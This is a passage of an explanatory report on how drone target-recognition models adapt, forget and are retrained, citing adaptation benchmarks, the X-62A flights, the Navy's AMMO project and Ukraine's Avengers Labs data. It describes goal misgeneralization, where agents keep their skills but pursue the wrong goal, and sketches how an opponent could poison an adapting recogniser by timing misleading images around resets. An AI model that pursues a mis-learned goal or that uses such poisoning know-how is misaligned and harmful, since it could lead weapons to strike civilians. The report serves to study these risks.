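Guha Majumdar and Saha also let the networks adapt through 256 batches without a restart, and accuracy did not collapse. Earlier work had shown that it can collapse in much longer runs. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) built a test of 7.5 million images from a thousand categories, in which one kind of degradation gradually changes into another, much as fog turns to rain. The test has three levels of difficulty, at which a network that did not adapt was right about 34%, 17% and 2% of the time.

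Nearly all the leading methods eventually collapsed, which the researchers define as doing worse than the unchanged network. At the easy level, Tent averaged 3.9% accuracy, against 34.1% for the unchanged network. A shorter test can miss this collapse. Another method, ETA, looked stable on an older test with a tenth as many images, where it reached 43.8% against 18.0% for the unchanged network. On the medium level of the new test, ETA averaged 1.1%, against 17.3% for the unchanged network.

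A collapsed network assigns almost every image to a few categories, regardless of content. It collapses by training on its own answers. Wrong answers shift its parameters in ways that produce more wrong answers, and the network grows more confident in them. A weapon that collapsed might classify everything as a military truck, or nothing as one. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) point out in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* that without true labels, nobody can tell a collapsed network from a correct one whose images come from only a few categories. For example, a drone over a supply road could report only trucks because its network has collapsed or because only trucks are there.

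At 30 frames a second, 7.5 million images would be about 69 hours of video, and a half-hour flight would produce 54,000. Collapse from length of use alone therefore seems less likely in one short flight than in a patrol that lasts for days, or in drones that keep their changes from one flight to the next. This comparison is rough, because consecutive video frames vary much less than the test images.

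### Resets and frozen copies

As a crude remedy, Press and colleagues restored the network's original parameters after every 1,000 steps of 64 images each and let it adapt again. With ETA's learning rule, this raised accuracy at the medium level from 1.1% to 38.9%, more than double that of the unchanged network.

Such a reset also erases whatever the network has usefully learned. Lim and colleagues instead measured how concentrated the network's answers were in a few categories, and triggered a reset when the concentration exceeded its running average. They reset only the layers nearest the output, where corruption from wrong labels tends to begin, and reset more layers when the concentration was higher. In a test that repeated four severe degradations twenty times, the network's accuracy rose from 35.7% on the first pass to 43.0% on the last. With resets at fixed intervals, it rose only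 from 35.6% to 35.8%.

A frozen copy of the original network can also keep adaptation stable. Many methods use two copies, a "student" that adapts and a "teacher" that supplies labels for it. The teacher usually follows the student slowly:

teacherₙ = β × teacherₙ₋₁ + (1 − β) × studentₙ

With the common setting β = 0.999, the original parameters account for 37% of the teacher's weighted average after 1,000 steps and less than 1% after 5,000. By then, the teacher's parameters include the student's errors, which the teacher is supposed to correct.

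In *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) tested a student network that learned to agree with a teacher network on a standard set of degraded images. On one pass through the images, the student reached 28.8% accuracy with a teacher that never changed and 27.3% with one that changed slowly. After twenty passes, the averages were 31.3% with the fixed teacher and 7.9% with the changing one. A network that did not keep learning scored 18.0%.

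The table compares three pairs of methods on versions of the test by Press and colleagues. The figures are percentages of correct answers, and guessing would give 0.1%.

| Experiment | Network left alone | Adapting without the safeguard | Adapting with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press and colleagues, medium level, full resets | 17.3 | 1.1 | 38.9 |
| Lim and colleagues, hard level, partial resets | 1.3 | 0.3 | 17.1 |
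| Sójka and colleagues, frozen teacher | 16.8 | 1.6 | 27.2 |

These effects are large, and they refute the idea that a network that adapts without labels must eventually become useless, but they do not fix the misclassification of the bus. A full reset restores the parameters that gave the bus 0.91, and a frozen teacher continues to label the bus a truck. Sójka and colleagues found that the student can outperform its teacher when the learning rule compares different views of the same picture instead of copying the teacher's answer, but still no step in the process supplies the correct label for the bus.

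The safeguards also have settings that someone must choose in advance. A teacher that changed very slowly (β = 0.9999) did better than the frozen one over twenty passes but far worse after a hundred. A crew would need to know roughly how long the software will run and how much conditions will change, both of which are hard to predict in a war.

### Tests with aerial images

In most of these experiments, the network only labels what a photograph shows, whereas a drone's recogniser must also locate the object in a wider scene. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of object detection, describes test-time adaptation as "barely explored" for object detection. It adds that memory and time are more limited during use, and that researchers still need ways to avoid collapse when a detector adapts to only one or a few images.

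Ngu, Taparia and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Distribution Shift*, used funding from the US Army and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to simulate a drone's view of a city in different weather. They trained one detector on 1,000 images without weather effects and five others on 1,000 images each, with a different effect dominating each set (rain, snow, fog, dust or falling leaves). Then they tested all six on mixed weather.

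On images like those in its training set, the clear-weather detector had a precision of 0.75 (three in four of its detections were correct) and a recall of 0.62 (it found 62% of the objects). In the hardest mixture, its precision fell to 0.16 and its recall to 0.14. The detectors trained in bad weather had a precision between 0.40 and 0.46 in that mixture, so varied training data helped even without adaptation.

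The researchers kept the detectors fixed and added rules, learned from the training images, that discard suspicious detections, for example when a pedestrian and a vehicle overlap. In the hardest mixture, the rules raised the clear-weather detector's precision from 0.16 to 0.54, so 46 of every 100 detections would be wrong instead of 84. Recall fell only from 0.14 to 0.13. The rules did not help the detectors trained in rain, fog or falling leaves.

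This kind of safeguard is attractive for a weapon because it makes the system hold back more often while the recogniser stays fixed and testable. But the experiment used simulated images and treated "vehicle" as a single category, so it did not test whether a detector can distinguish a bus from a military truck.

Weather is also only part of what changes between two places. According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), real shifts often combine a change in how things look with a change in how common they are. When a drone moves from a supply road to a town, the light is different and buses are much more common. Software that adapts well to the light may still misjudge how common buses are.

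### New targets and forgotten ones

Armed forces may also want a recogniser to learn a new type of vehicle from examples that people have labelled correctly. The main danger then is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on the new examples alone changes parameters that the model needs to recognise older categories.

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, demonstrated this with handwritten digits. They made each new task by scrambling the pixels of every image in a fixed way. With ordinary training, the network lost accuracy on the first task as it learned the second, and lost more with each further task. Their remedy, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty to the loss:

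L = L_new + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the value of parameter i after the old task, Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on it, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. The penalty acts like a spring attached to each parameter, stiffer for the more important ones. In a second experiment, a program trained on ten Atari games in turn learned to play several with the penalty, but never more than one without it. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the method in a paper of the same title and confirmed on digit images that it reduces forgetting and slightly slows new learning.

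The penalty protects mistakes as well as skills. If a recogniser has learned to treat luggage on a roof as a sign of a military truck, the parameters behind that error may be among those whose changes the penalty restricts most.

The most relevant military experiment uses synthetic aperture radar, which produces images at night and through cloud. In *Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning For Efficient SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), Karantaidis, Pantsios and colleagues used funding from the European Defence Fund to train networks on a public set of radar images of ten types of ground target. The networks first learned four types from plentiful images, then the other six one at a time, from five images each, without access to the earlier images.

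Accuracy fell from 99.5% to 52.1% with one older method and from 99.7% to 64.8% with the best earlier method. With the researchers' new method, it fell from 94.5% to 83.6%, starting about five points below the best earlier method but ending nearly nineteen points above it. The new method combines two networks, one of them frozen, and stores a compact summary of each vehicle type so that new types interfere less with old ones.

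Some of these losses come from the harder task of choosing among ten types instead of four, rather than from forgetting. Retraining a network from scratch on all ten would show how much of the drop came from the harder choice. Every object in the test was one of the ten targets, so the results don't show how often the networks would mistake some other vehicle for one of them. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists recognizing objects outside the known categories as a research direction separate from adding new categories without forgetting. Researchers are still working on forgetting, and *Optical-Guided Neural Collapse for SAR Few-Shot Class Incremental Learning* (2026) proposes another remedy for it.

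Replay means mixing older examples into the training data. Kirkpatrick and colleagues acknowledge that a network does not forget if it trains on all tasks together, but the store of examples grows with the number of tasks. *MSSR* (2026) describes replay as particularly practical for large language models, because the alternatives become resource-intensive or unreliable at that size.

Recent work on language models has found that the training method also affects how much a model forgets. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than training on given answers, with equal or better results on the new task. It attributes this to learning from the model's own current outputs. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports the same pattern for language models and simulated robots. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found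 that a small language model trained with reinforcement learning kept more of its old abilities but adapted more slowly.

*Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found little forgetting when large pretrained models for robots learned tasks one after another by reinforcement learning. Removing any one of several factors, including the large pretrained model, brought the forgetting back. Size alone apparently doesn't prevent forgetting, since *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) summarises an earlier study in which larger language models forgot more.

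These are real successes, but a simulator can reliably detect whether a robot has closed the drawer. A weapon's reward would be less reliable, so even if the weapon forgot less, it could learn a new error while keeping its older skills.

### Losing the ability to learn

A network can retain its performance on old tasks, which researchers call stability, and still lose plasticity, the ability to learn from new data. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tested plasticity with thousands of small tasks, each made from a pair of image categories, such as stop signs and school buses. The network trained on each pair and then classified new images from the same pair. Since the tasks stayed equally difficult on average, a fall in accuracy meant the network was learning less well.

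The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did about as well as a simple linear model, or worse. In the preprint, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), accuracy fell from 89% to 77%.

A second experiment added categories five at a time until there were a hundred, and the network kept training on the old ones. At first it did better than a network retrained from scratch at each stage. After 40 categories it fell behind, and the gap grew to 5% by the end. In a third experiment, a standard reinforcement-learning program trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk on a floor with constant friction. Performance improved for about 3 million training steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the robot failed in every attempt.

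Two remedies worked well. One keeps the parameters small, and the other, called continual backpropagation, resets a tiny fraction of little-used units at each step. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) proposes another remedy, raising the learning rate again after it has effectively shrunk. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) argues that the usual tests exaggerate the problem because their tasks change abruptly, while conditions outside the laboratory often change gradually.

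A drone that flies for half an hour and then explodes will hardly have this problem. The problem is more relevant to a model shared by a fleet, if engineers update the same parameters every week for years. They can avoid it by occasionally training a new network on all the data, which Dohare and colleagues describe as the most common practice when there is a lot of new data.

### Skills that carry over when the goal does not

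In all the failures described so far, the model becomes less competent. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that remained competent in a new setting but pursued the wrong goal. In the video game CoinRun, an agent earned a reward for reaching a coin, which during training was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The reward was correct, but during training the agent could earn it either by aiming for the coin or by going right.

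Other games produced similar results. An agent that had learned to reach a yellow line in a maze later had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Another agent trained where keys were scarce and earned rewards for opening chests with them. When keys became plentiful, it often collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys earned it nothing.

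More varied training made goal errors in CoinRun much rarer, even when only 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find them anywhere in new levels.

Continued learning can also help. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent that kept learning in the changed levels, without any reward there, pursued the coin correctly. However, this evidence comes from a game with few objects and one clear goal.

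A weapon could have the same fault. If nearly every vehicle on a certain road in the training footage was military, a drone's recogniser might partly learn to identify the road instead of the truck, and still pass every test that used similar footage. Once civilian traffic returned, the drone would accurately track and hit buses. Langosco and colleagues consider such wrong goals potentially more dangerous than lost skills, because a system that fails to act sensibly at all can only cause accidents.

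### Corrupted examples

Preset programs degraded the images in the adaptation tests, and nobody chose the images to mislead the network, so the experiments give only indirect evidence about deliberate corruption. Sójka and colleagues split each learning step into a useful part, which correct labels would have produced, and an error caused by wrong labels. An opponent who controls what the camera sees could try to push all these errors in the same direction.

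Filters might keep out some bad examples. The EATA method, for instance, skips images the network is too uncertain about. But a confident mistake can still pass. At the setting Guha Majumdar and Saha used for ten categories, an image with a score of 0.91 counts as certain enough to learn from, whether or not the network has classified it correctly.

EATA's second filter skips images whose predictions resemble earlier ones. Together, the two filters left so little learning that EATA's accuracy differed by only 0.09 points on average from the accuracy with new averages alone. The second filter was probably too strict for ten categories. It rejected any prediction with a similarity above 0.05, but a confident prediction has a similarity of about 0.32 to an average spread evenly over ten categories. A threshold that low would keep out nearly all the good examples along with the corrupted ones.

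Resets and frozen teacher copies should also limit the damage, since a reset erases what the network has learned and a frozen copy does not learn it. But their designers built them to handle accidental errors, and an opponent who knew when the next reset was due could concentrate the misleading images before it.

### Combat feedback, a thinking enemy and the cost of a strike

In the image experiments, the network's answers do not affect which pictures it sees next, whereas a weapon's strikes change what it sees next. Smoke covers the road, drivers choose another route, and the enemy moves its trucks. The walking robot of Dohare and colleagues did influence its own data, and its program failed worse than their image classifiers, but even that program received an exact measurement of how far the robot had walked. None of these experiments can show how a network learns when its feedback comes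 from somebody's mistaken identification of a burnt wreck.

Fog and blur also do not respond to the network. Lim and colleagues made their test somewhat less predictable by randomly varying how long each degradation lasted. At the hard level, resets at fixed intervals slightly reduced the accuracy of one strong method, from 16.5% to 16.0%, while their own method of timing resets raised it to 21.6%. Random timing is still much easier to deal with than an enemy who studies captured drones and changes the appearance of its vehicles at the worst moment.

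The main measure in these image experiments is accuracy, which counts every mistake equally. Suppose a weapon's recogniser classifies 1,000 vehicles and mislabels 200 tanks and 10 buses as military trucks. After adapting, it mislabels only 60 tanks, but 40 buses. Its accuracy has risen from 79% to 90%, which would be an excellent result in any of the experiments above. If the weapon attacks both tanks and military trucks, confusing the two makes little difference to whom it kills, but it now attacks four times as many buses.

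## Trials and war: retraining between missions

Armed forces correct their models on the ground, between missions. The steps are similar across projects, but they have taken anywhere from a few hours to a year.

UNIAN's *Україна "дарує" союзникам 5 мільйонів відео з війни для навчання ШІ*, which relays a New York Times report, describes how companies use Avengers Labs, the Ukrainian defence ministry's platform for training military models. Developers first decide what the drone should destroy and choose thousands or tens of thousands of images of that kind of target. They train the model in a "sandbox", an isolated computer system, and count its false alarms and missed targets. If the counts are low enough, they load the model into a drone's fire-control computer. A target type from the platform's menu, such as "tanks", then appears in the weapon's menu, where a soldier selects it before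 launching the drone.

The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the armed forces, outlines a similar cycle for a US Navy project in *Fiddler Labs — AMMO*. This cycle adds two steps, in which software monitors the model after deployment and engineers compile each new version for the drone's hardware. The supplier, Fiddler, built the monitoring software to detect distribution shift. An alert from such software might have drawn attention to the bus with luggage on its roof, but a person would still have had to identify it.

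### A fighter jet with new software every morning

The best-documented fast retraining cycle comes from the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force modified for experiments. In the Air Combat Evolution programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, software "agents" flew it in mock dogfights, choosing its manoeuvres.

The agents trained in simulators using reinforcement learning. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, they learned from "billions" of simulated runs and consistently beat human pilots in simulation. But the simulation had no rule against overloading the airframe, so an agent could win with a manoeuvre that would have broken a real aircraft. Engineers added airframe limits before the first flights.

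Those flights took place in December 2022. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that four teams flew different agents over several days against simulated enemies, with simulated weapons. The programme's manager, Ryan Hefron, reported no major problems but some differences from the simulations, which he had expected. In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes this as the first such test in the air. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

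The Defense Department counted 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 (DefenseScoop, 2024). Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across those flights, or nearly 5,000 lines per flight. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, all 21 flights took place before the dogfights, so the total may be slightly higher. The line count is a poor measure of learning, because retraining can change every parameter in a network without adding a line of code, and engineers can rewrite thousands of lines without retraining anything.

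Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that the team retrained the AI daily, updating its software overnight for a flight the next morning. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said the team could update AI agents with flight data and fly them again within hours. Crews sometimes loaded an adapted agent from a laptop beside the aircraft, or even after take-off.

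An update after take-off is a borderline case. People changed the software, so the aircraft was not learning during its mission. But in a weapon, a similar update would raise one of the same problems as learning, because the version that attacks would not be the version the crew checked before launch.

The team could work this fast partly because a bad update was unlikely to kill anyone. The X-62A had two protections that a small drone on a one-way attack lacks. It carried safety pilots who could disengage the AI independently, and Kohler reports that they never had to during the dogfights. Hefron said the same of the earlier flights. The laboratory's official also credited the aircraft's "safety trip" system, which let the team test new agents without airworthiness problems.

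The trials are good evidence that engineers can retrain a flying agent overnight, but weak evidence of how much the retraining helped, because DARPA and the Air Force measured their own programme and Hefron declined to give the classified results of the dogfights. The agents also had an easier learning problem than a system that must recognise targets on a road from the air, because instruments recorded exactly how the aircraft had flown and no agent had to work out whether the other aircraft was a legitimate target.

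### Teaching underwater drones to find new mines

The US Navy's Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations) retrains the models that underwater drones use to find sea mines. The drones scan the seabed with sonar, and the models distinguish explosives from objects such as fish traps. A model that works over sand may fail over rock or debris. Alex Campbell of the Defense Innovation Unit told Bloomberg in 2024 that the floor of the Red Sea does not look like the seabed near Hawaii.

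Nick Ksiazek, the Marine Corps major in charge of the project, said deploying a new model had once taken six months and now took less than a week. Crews previously had to take the drones out of the water to update them, but they can now send the new model remotely when a drone surfaces.

Domino Data Lab, one of the project's contractors, says the project cut retraining from 12 months to 6 days and deployment from 6 months to 6 days. Stone (2026), in *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options*, reports only one reduction, from up to six months to days, and attributes it to Domino. The company's chief operating officer also told Stone that drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz "in a week rather than a year".

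These numbers don't quite match. If deployment follows retraining, Domino's figures add up to 12 days, down from 18 months. If the two overlap, the total could be close to a week. Still, an officer and a contractor agree that the process now takes days instead of months, and the Navy has funded the project. Bloomberg reported that the first contracts with five firms were worth up to $7.5 million. Domino received another $16.5 million in 2025, according to Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025), and a contract worth up to $99.7 million in April 2026.

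None of this shows how accurate the retrained models are. Campbell said the technology had halved seabed search time, and that missions used ten fewer sailors and ended two days sooner. A model that missed more mines could save just as much time and labor. Domino had a commercial interest, Campbell and Ksiazek were describing their own unit's project, and a Navy spokesman had no immediate comment for Stone.

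Unlike a drone strike, an AMMO search leaves the object intact, so a diver or a second drone can check whether it was a mine or a fish trap. Sailors also review the images before they clear a shipping lane, and their decisions can serve as labels. But if they review only the images the model flagged, a mine it missed will produce no label, just like a vehicle that a strike drone flew past.

### Lifelong learning and its successors

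DARPA has also paid for research on the more ambitious kind of learning. Its Lifelong Learning Machines programme, which began in 2017, sought systems that would keep learning while in use without losing what they had already learned. There is no public sign that a later programme has put such a system into a weapon.

The more recent American projects mostly make it easier for people to replace software. AMMO's contracts of 2025 and 2026 pay for faster retraining. The Air Force has separated the autonomy software of its new uncrewed jets from the airframe so that it can buy the two from different companies. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* reports that one of these jets, the YFQ-44A, switched between Shield AI's and Anduril's programs in mid-flight. Both programs were already on board, so the switch required no learning, though it may have changed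 the aircraft's behaviour considerably.

### Guidance for the last seconds of an attack

In Ukraine, drones most often use machine vision to stay locked on a target that a person has chosen, as the Bumblebee drone did with the warehouse near Borysivka. Soldiers call this last-mile autonomy. According to Hindustan Times, both armies have flown drones with machine vision for two years and now use this kind of guidance routinely. In 2025, the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, described Russia's Tyuvik attack drones as having software that homes in on targets their operators have picked.

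In September 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry said the number of successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. It published no starting number, so the increase could be from 50 strikes to 500 or from 5,000 to 50,000. The increase also doesn't show that the guidance improved, because the army could have achieved it by putting the same software on ten times as many drones, with the same share of them hitting their targets.

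*Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, is more useful because it states the conditions of a trial that month. (Brave1 is the government's defence-technology cluster.) Seven companies each had up to three attempts to hit a moving, lightly armoured vehicle. The drone had to fly two kilometres, lock onto the vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Two hits out of three were enough to pass. Six companies passed, and the ministry recommended their products for purchase.

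Three attempts say little about any one product. If a drone hits with probability p and the attempts are independent, its chance of passing is

3p²(1 − p) + p³

A drone that hits half the time would pass half the time, and one that hits four times in five would pass about 90% of the time. Six passes out of seven suggest that the companies' drones were fairly good on average, but the six could easily include one or two mediocre drones.

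The larger gap is that the published conditions describe a single vehicle and mention no buses, lorries or other civilian traffic. The trial therefore measured whether a drone could follow a military vehicle to impact, not whether its software could tell that vehicle from anything else. This is a reasonable first test of last-mile guidance, since the operator is supposed to identify the target. It would not be enough for a drone that chooses its own target, because the ability to tell military vehicles from civilian ones would then be the most important thing to test.

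Which decision remains with a person also matters. According to the ministry's statement, a human decides to carry out each strike. In RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель*, soldiers decide whether to use automatic guidance on a particular mission. A soldier using last-mile guidance can make both decisions at once, but a soldier using a weapon that searches an area for a category of target could decide to use that function without ever seeing what the weapon attacks.

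Manufacturers make stronger claims. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, says its TFL-1 guidance module starts at $150 and multiplies a drone's hit rate by two to five. A fivefold improvement is possible only if the drones previously hit at most one time in five, so the upper figure probably reflects heavy jamming or inexperienced pilots. It is little evidence of how much a good pilot with a clear signal would benefit.

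### Five million frames from the front

Retraining relies on footage, and Ukraine has more recent combat footage than almost anyone. Interfax-Ukraine's *Українські оборонні компанії тренуватимуть власний ШІ на платформі Avengers Labs* reports that the Avengers Labs platform holds 5 million annotated frames, most of them from Delta, the army's battle-management system, and that the ministry constantly adds new ones. UNIAN instead reports more than 5 million videos, many of them raw and thousands of them labeled.

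The difference matters because a frame is a single still image. At 30 frames a second, 5 million frames would make about 46 hours of continuous video, whereas the collection that Hale described for the American company Enabled Intelligence runs to 500,000 hours. Engineers usually label only a selection of frames, since neighbouring ones are nearly identical, so 5 million labelled frames may represent far more than 46 hours of flying. Training a recogniser depends on the number of varied, correctly labelled images, and hours of raw video are a poor guide to that number.

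Ukraine first announced in March 2026 that it would open its battlefield data to allies. Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models* quoted Mykhailo Fedorov, the defence minister at the time, on the millions of annotated images gathered from tens of thousands of combat flights. Britain signed an agreement in August, and in September its defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose projects. About 30 Ukrainian companies already use the platform. Access is free, but Fakti.bg's *Ukraine Provides Its Allies with 5 Million Military Videos* reports that companies must license any resulting software to the Ukrainian army.

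A second platform, Brave1 Dataroom, focuses on enemy drones in the air. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says it is built on software from the American company Palantir and lets firms train, test and validate models with ordinary and thermal images of targets such as Shahed attack drones. More than 100 Ukrainian companies use it. *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*, by the ministry, sets out a plan to put computer vision and AI on every drone at the front.

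Sharing data this way gives companies older data and limits how closely they can examine it. Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, reports that Ukraine anonymises the data and delays their release to protect soldiers who are still fighting, and that British firms cannot download them. The delay is sensible, but it means that an outside company trains on data from an earlier stage of the war. If the enemy has since laid tyres on its tanks, a model retrained overnight may still not recognise the tanks. UNIAN adds that companies have no direct access to the videos. Their engineers can count a model's false alarms but may struggle to see what caused them.

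Livingstone and Interfax-Ukraine list only military target categories: tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones. A recogniser needs many labelled examples of buses to learn what one looks like. The collection may contain buses as background or under headings that the ministry hasn't published. If it doesn't, every company that trains on it could end up with a recogniser that identifies buses poorly, even if their drones are very different.

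Some developers use this footage without permission. CNA's *Russian team 'misused' Claude AI to train a killer drone* describes a case from a September 2026 report by Anthropic, the American company behind the AI model Claude. A small team in Russia, probably of freelancers, used Claude's coding tool to help build software for a swarm of attack drones that could choose targets and detonate without a person's approval. The team's target categories included "person". The team took Ukrainian combat footage from the internet and sorted it into "enemy" and "friendly", which left no correct category for civilians.

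The team apparently tested its software only against a simulated target location, and the account does not show that anyone used it in combat. It does show how easily public videos can be turned into a training set. It also suggests a weakness in scraped data, since people tend to publish strikes that went well. Some videos may also be mislabeled. For example, a crew may have misidentified the truck in a video titled as the destruction of an enemy truck.

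### What the V2U contains

Ukrainian intelligence says the Russian V2U attack drone chooses its own targets. According to the agency's disclosures, reported in International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*, the drone has an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer, a Sony light sensor, an Intel wireless adapter and many Chinese parts. It navigates by comparing live camera images with terrain photographs loaded before launch, which reduces its dependence on satellite navigation.

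This method doesn't require the model to change in flight. If snow or shelling alters the landscape, the crew would have to load new photographs before the next flight. Nothing in the disclosure indicates that the V2U learns in flight, but the evidence is second-hand and comes from an agency of a country at war with the drone's makers, so it doesn't rule out such learning.

Investigators of the July strike in Zaporizhzhia had better access to another drone's software because its computer was unencrypted. They found stored terrain images and code that specified what to attack, which is also consistent with a fixed model.

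The reported abilities of a related drone, the MS001, include thermal vision, resistance to false navigation signals, and changing its flight path when other drones in the group are lost. A program with fixed parameters can do all of these things, but people easily come to describe such equipment as thinking. The Ukrainian general Vladyslav Klochkov wrote of the MS001, "It doesn't carry coordinates, it thinks."

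### Accuracy in the field

Ukraine's defence ministry says its own recogniser, which it trained on the Avengers data, analyses more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and detects 70% of all enemy targets in real time. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets, not more", because they are camouflaged.

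Both statements could be true. Calculating a detection rate requires a list of the targets that were there, and that list is usually made up of the ones people found in the footage. Suppose 100 vehicles are hidden along a front. Analysts find 60 of them in the video, and the software finds 42 of those 60 and no others. Its detection rate is 70% of the vehicles on the analysts' list but 42% of all the vehicles. The ministry has not published how it drew up its list, so this is only one possible explanation. The two figures may also be for different tasks, since the ministry's system searches video and staff look at the results, while Matviyuk was speaking of targeting by drones.

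Matviyuk's figure is an impression from experience, and he offered no counts. It still deserves some weight because he sells semi-autonomous drones and had little to gain from understating what the technology can do. Retraining does not seem to have solved the problem he describes. The ministry had said earlier, according to Mezha's *Завдяки ШІ Сили оборони щотижня виявляють 12 тис. одиниць техніки РФ*, that developers were training the model on new data to improve its recognition of tanks hidden in woods.

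The feared chain starts when the software mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank. There is even less evidence about this error than about missed tanks, which are military failures. An unnamed representative of a company that uses its system in combat said that false alarms had stayed below 5% during training, according to Головне в Україні's *Україна відкрила союзникам унікальну базу з п’яти мільйонів бойових відео*. If this means that fewer than 5% of the alarms were false, then at least 19 in 20 were correct. If it means that the model raised an alarm for fewer than 5% of harmless objects, then about half of its alarms could be false on a road where civilian vehicles greatly outnumber military ones, as in the earlier example of the thousand objects. Either way, the company measured the rate in training, where the images resemble those the model has learned from.

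The American figures are older but less flattering, so it is unlikely that anyone chose them for publicity. The US military's Maven Smart System, a decision-support system, combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals. According to Pentagon data from a 2024 Bloomberg report, cited by Military Times, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its rate fell below 30%. The software has had more than two years of development since then, so these figures are not a reliable measure of its present accuracy, but they show how much poor conditions alone can reduce it.

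An experimental targeting program that the US Air Force tried in 2021 did even worse. It was correct about 25% of the time in real conditions but reported 90% confidence. "It was confidently wrong," said Daniel Simpson, then a major general, who blamed the training data. If all its detections had scored 0.90, a drone set to attack at 0.80 or above would have attacked every one, and about three in four of those attacks would have been mistakes.

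Simpson's explanation supports retraining, since better data might have fixed the fault. It also supports testing each new version in the field before use, because the confidence score did not indicate the fault.

### How much testing fits into six days

The table collects the cycle lengths that developers and officials have stated. For Avengers Labs, neither the ministry nor its partners have given one.

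| System | Earlier cycle | Newer cycle | Who stated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-62A flight agents | not stated | overnight, sometimes hours | Flying; Air Force Research Laboratory |
| AMMO, deployment | 6 months | under a week | the project's leader, in Bloomberg |
| AMMO, retraining | 12 months | 6 days | Domino Data Lab |
| Scaleout's drone recogniser | weeks | hours | Ultralytics |

Engineers can shorten the cycle without making the test worse. Suppose they want to be 95% sure that a recogniser mistakes fewer than 1% of buses for trucks. By a common rule of thumb, it must classify about 3/0.01 = 300 independent pictures of buses without a mistake, or about 3,000 if the limit is 0.1%. A computer can classify 3,000 pictures in minutes, so running the test takes almost none of the six days.

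Collecting the pictures takes longer. They should come from the area where the drone will fly next, show buses as they look this month, and have labels that somebody has checked. They also have to stay out of the training set, although engineers in a hurry will want to train on the newest images. If a crew reuses last year's test pictures, a new version can pass quickly without anyone learning how it handles this year's traffic.

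A force that retrains every six days also installs more versions, about 60 a year against two with a six-month cycle. If 2% of versions contain a serious new fault that the tests miss (an invented figure), the chance of at least one such version in a year is about 70% with the fast cycle and 4% with the slow one. But each faulty version is in use for six days instead of six months. If each new version removes the previous fault, the force spends an average of 2% of its time with a faulty model in both cases, so the fast cycle is no more dangerous. It becomes more dangerous if haste triples the share of faults that the tests miss, or if nobody notices a fault and the next version inherits it.

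None of the projects has published how many faulty versions its tests caught or missed. In each project, people could also step in before the model caused serious harm. The X-62A had safety pilots, AMMO has sailors who review the images, and every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times said an operator makes the final decision to strike. These checks can catch errors that the tests missed, so the projects' success gives little indication of how the same quick updates would work in a weapon without such checks. UNIAN reports that Russia and Ukraine have both used small numbers of fully autonomous attack drones, and that Fedorov, now a former minister, has set up an investment fund to bring a fully autonomous AI weapon to the battlefield next year.

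Faster retraining also does not help anyone discover wrong strikes sooner. Military Times, citing Politico, reports that in early 2026 US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence by about 90%, and the team that assesses civilian casualties at Central Command from ten people to one. Because of these cuts, engineers who can retrain a model in six days may wait longer to learn that it has been attacking buses.

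## Whether a mission can be called off after launch

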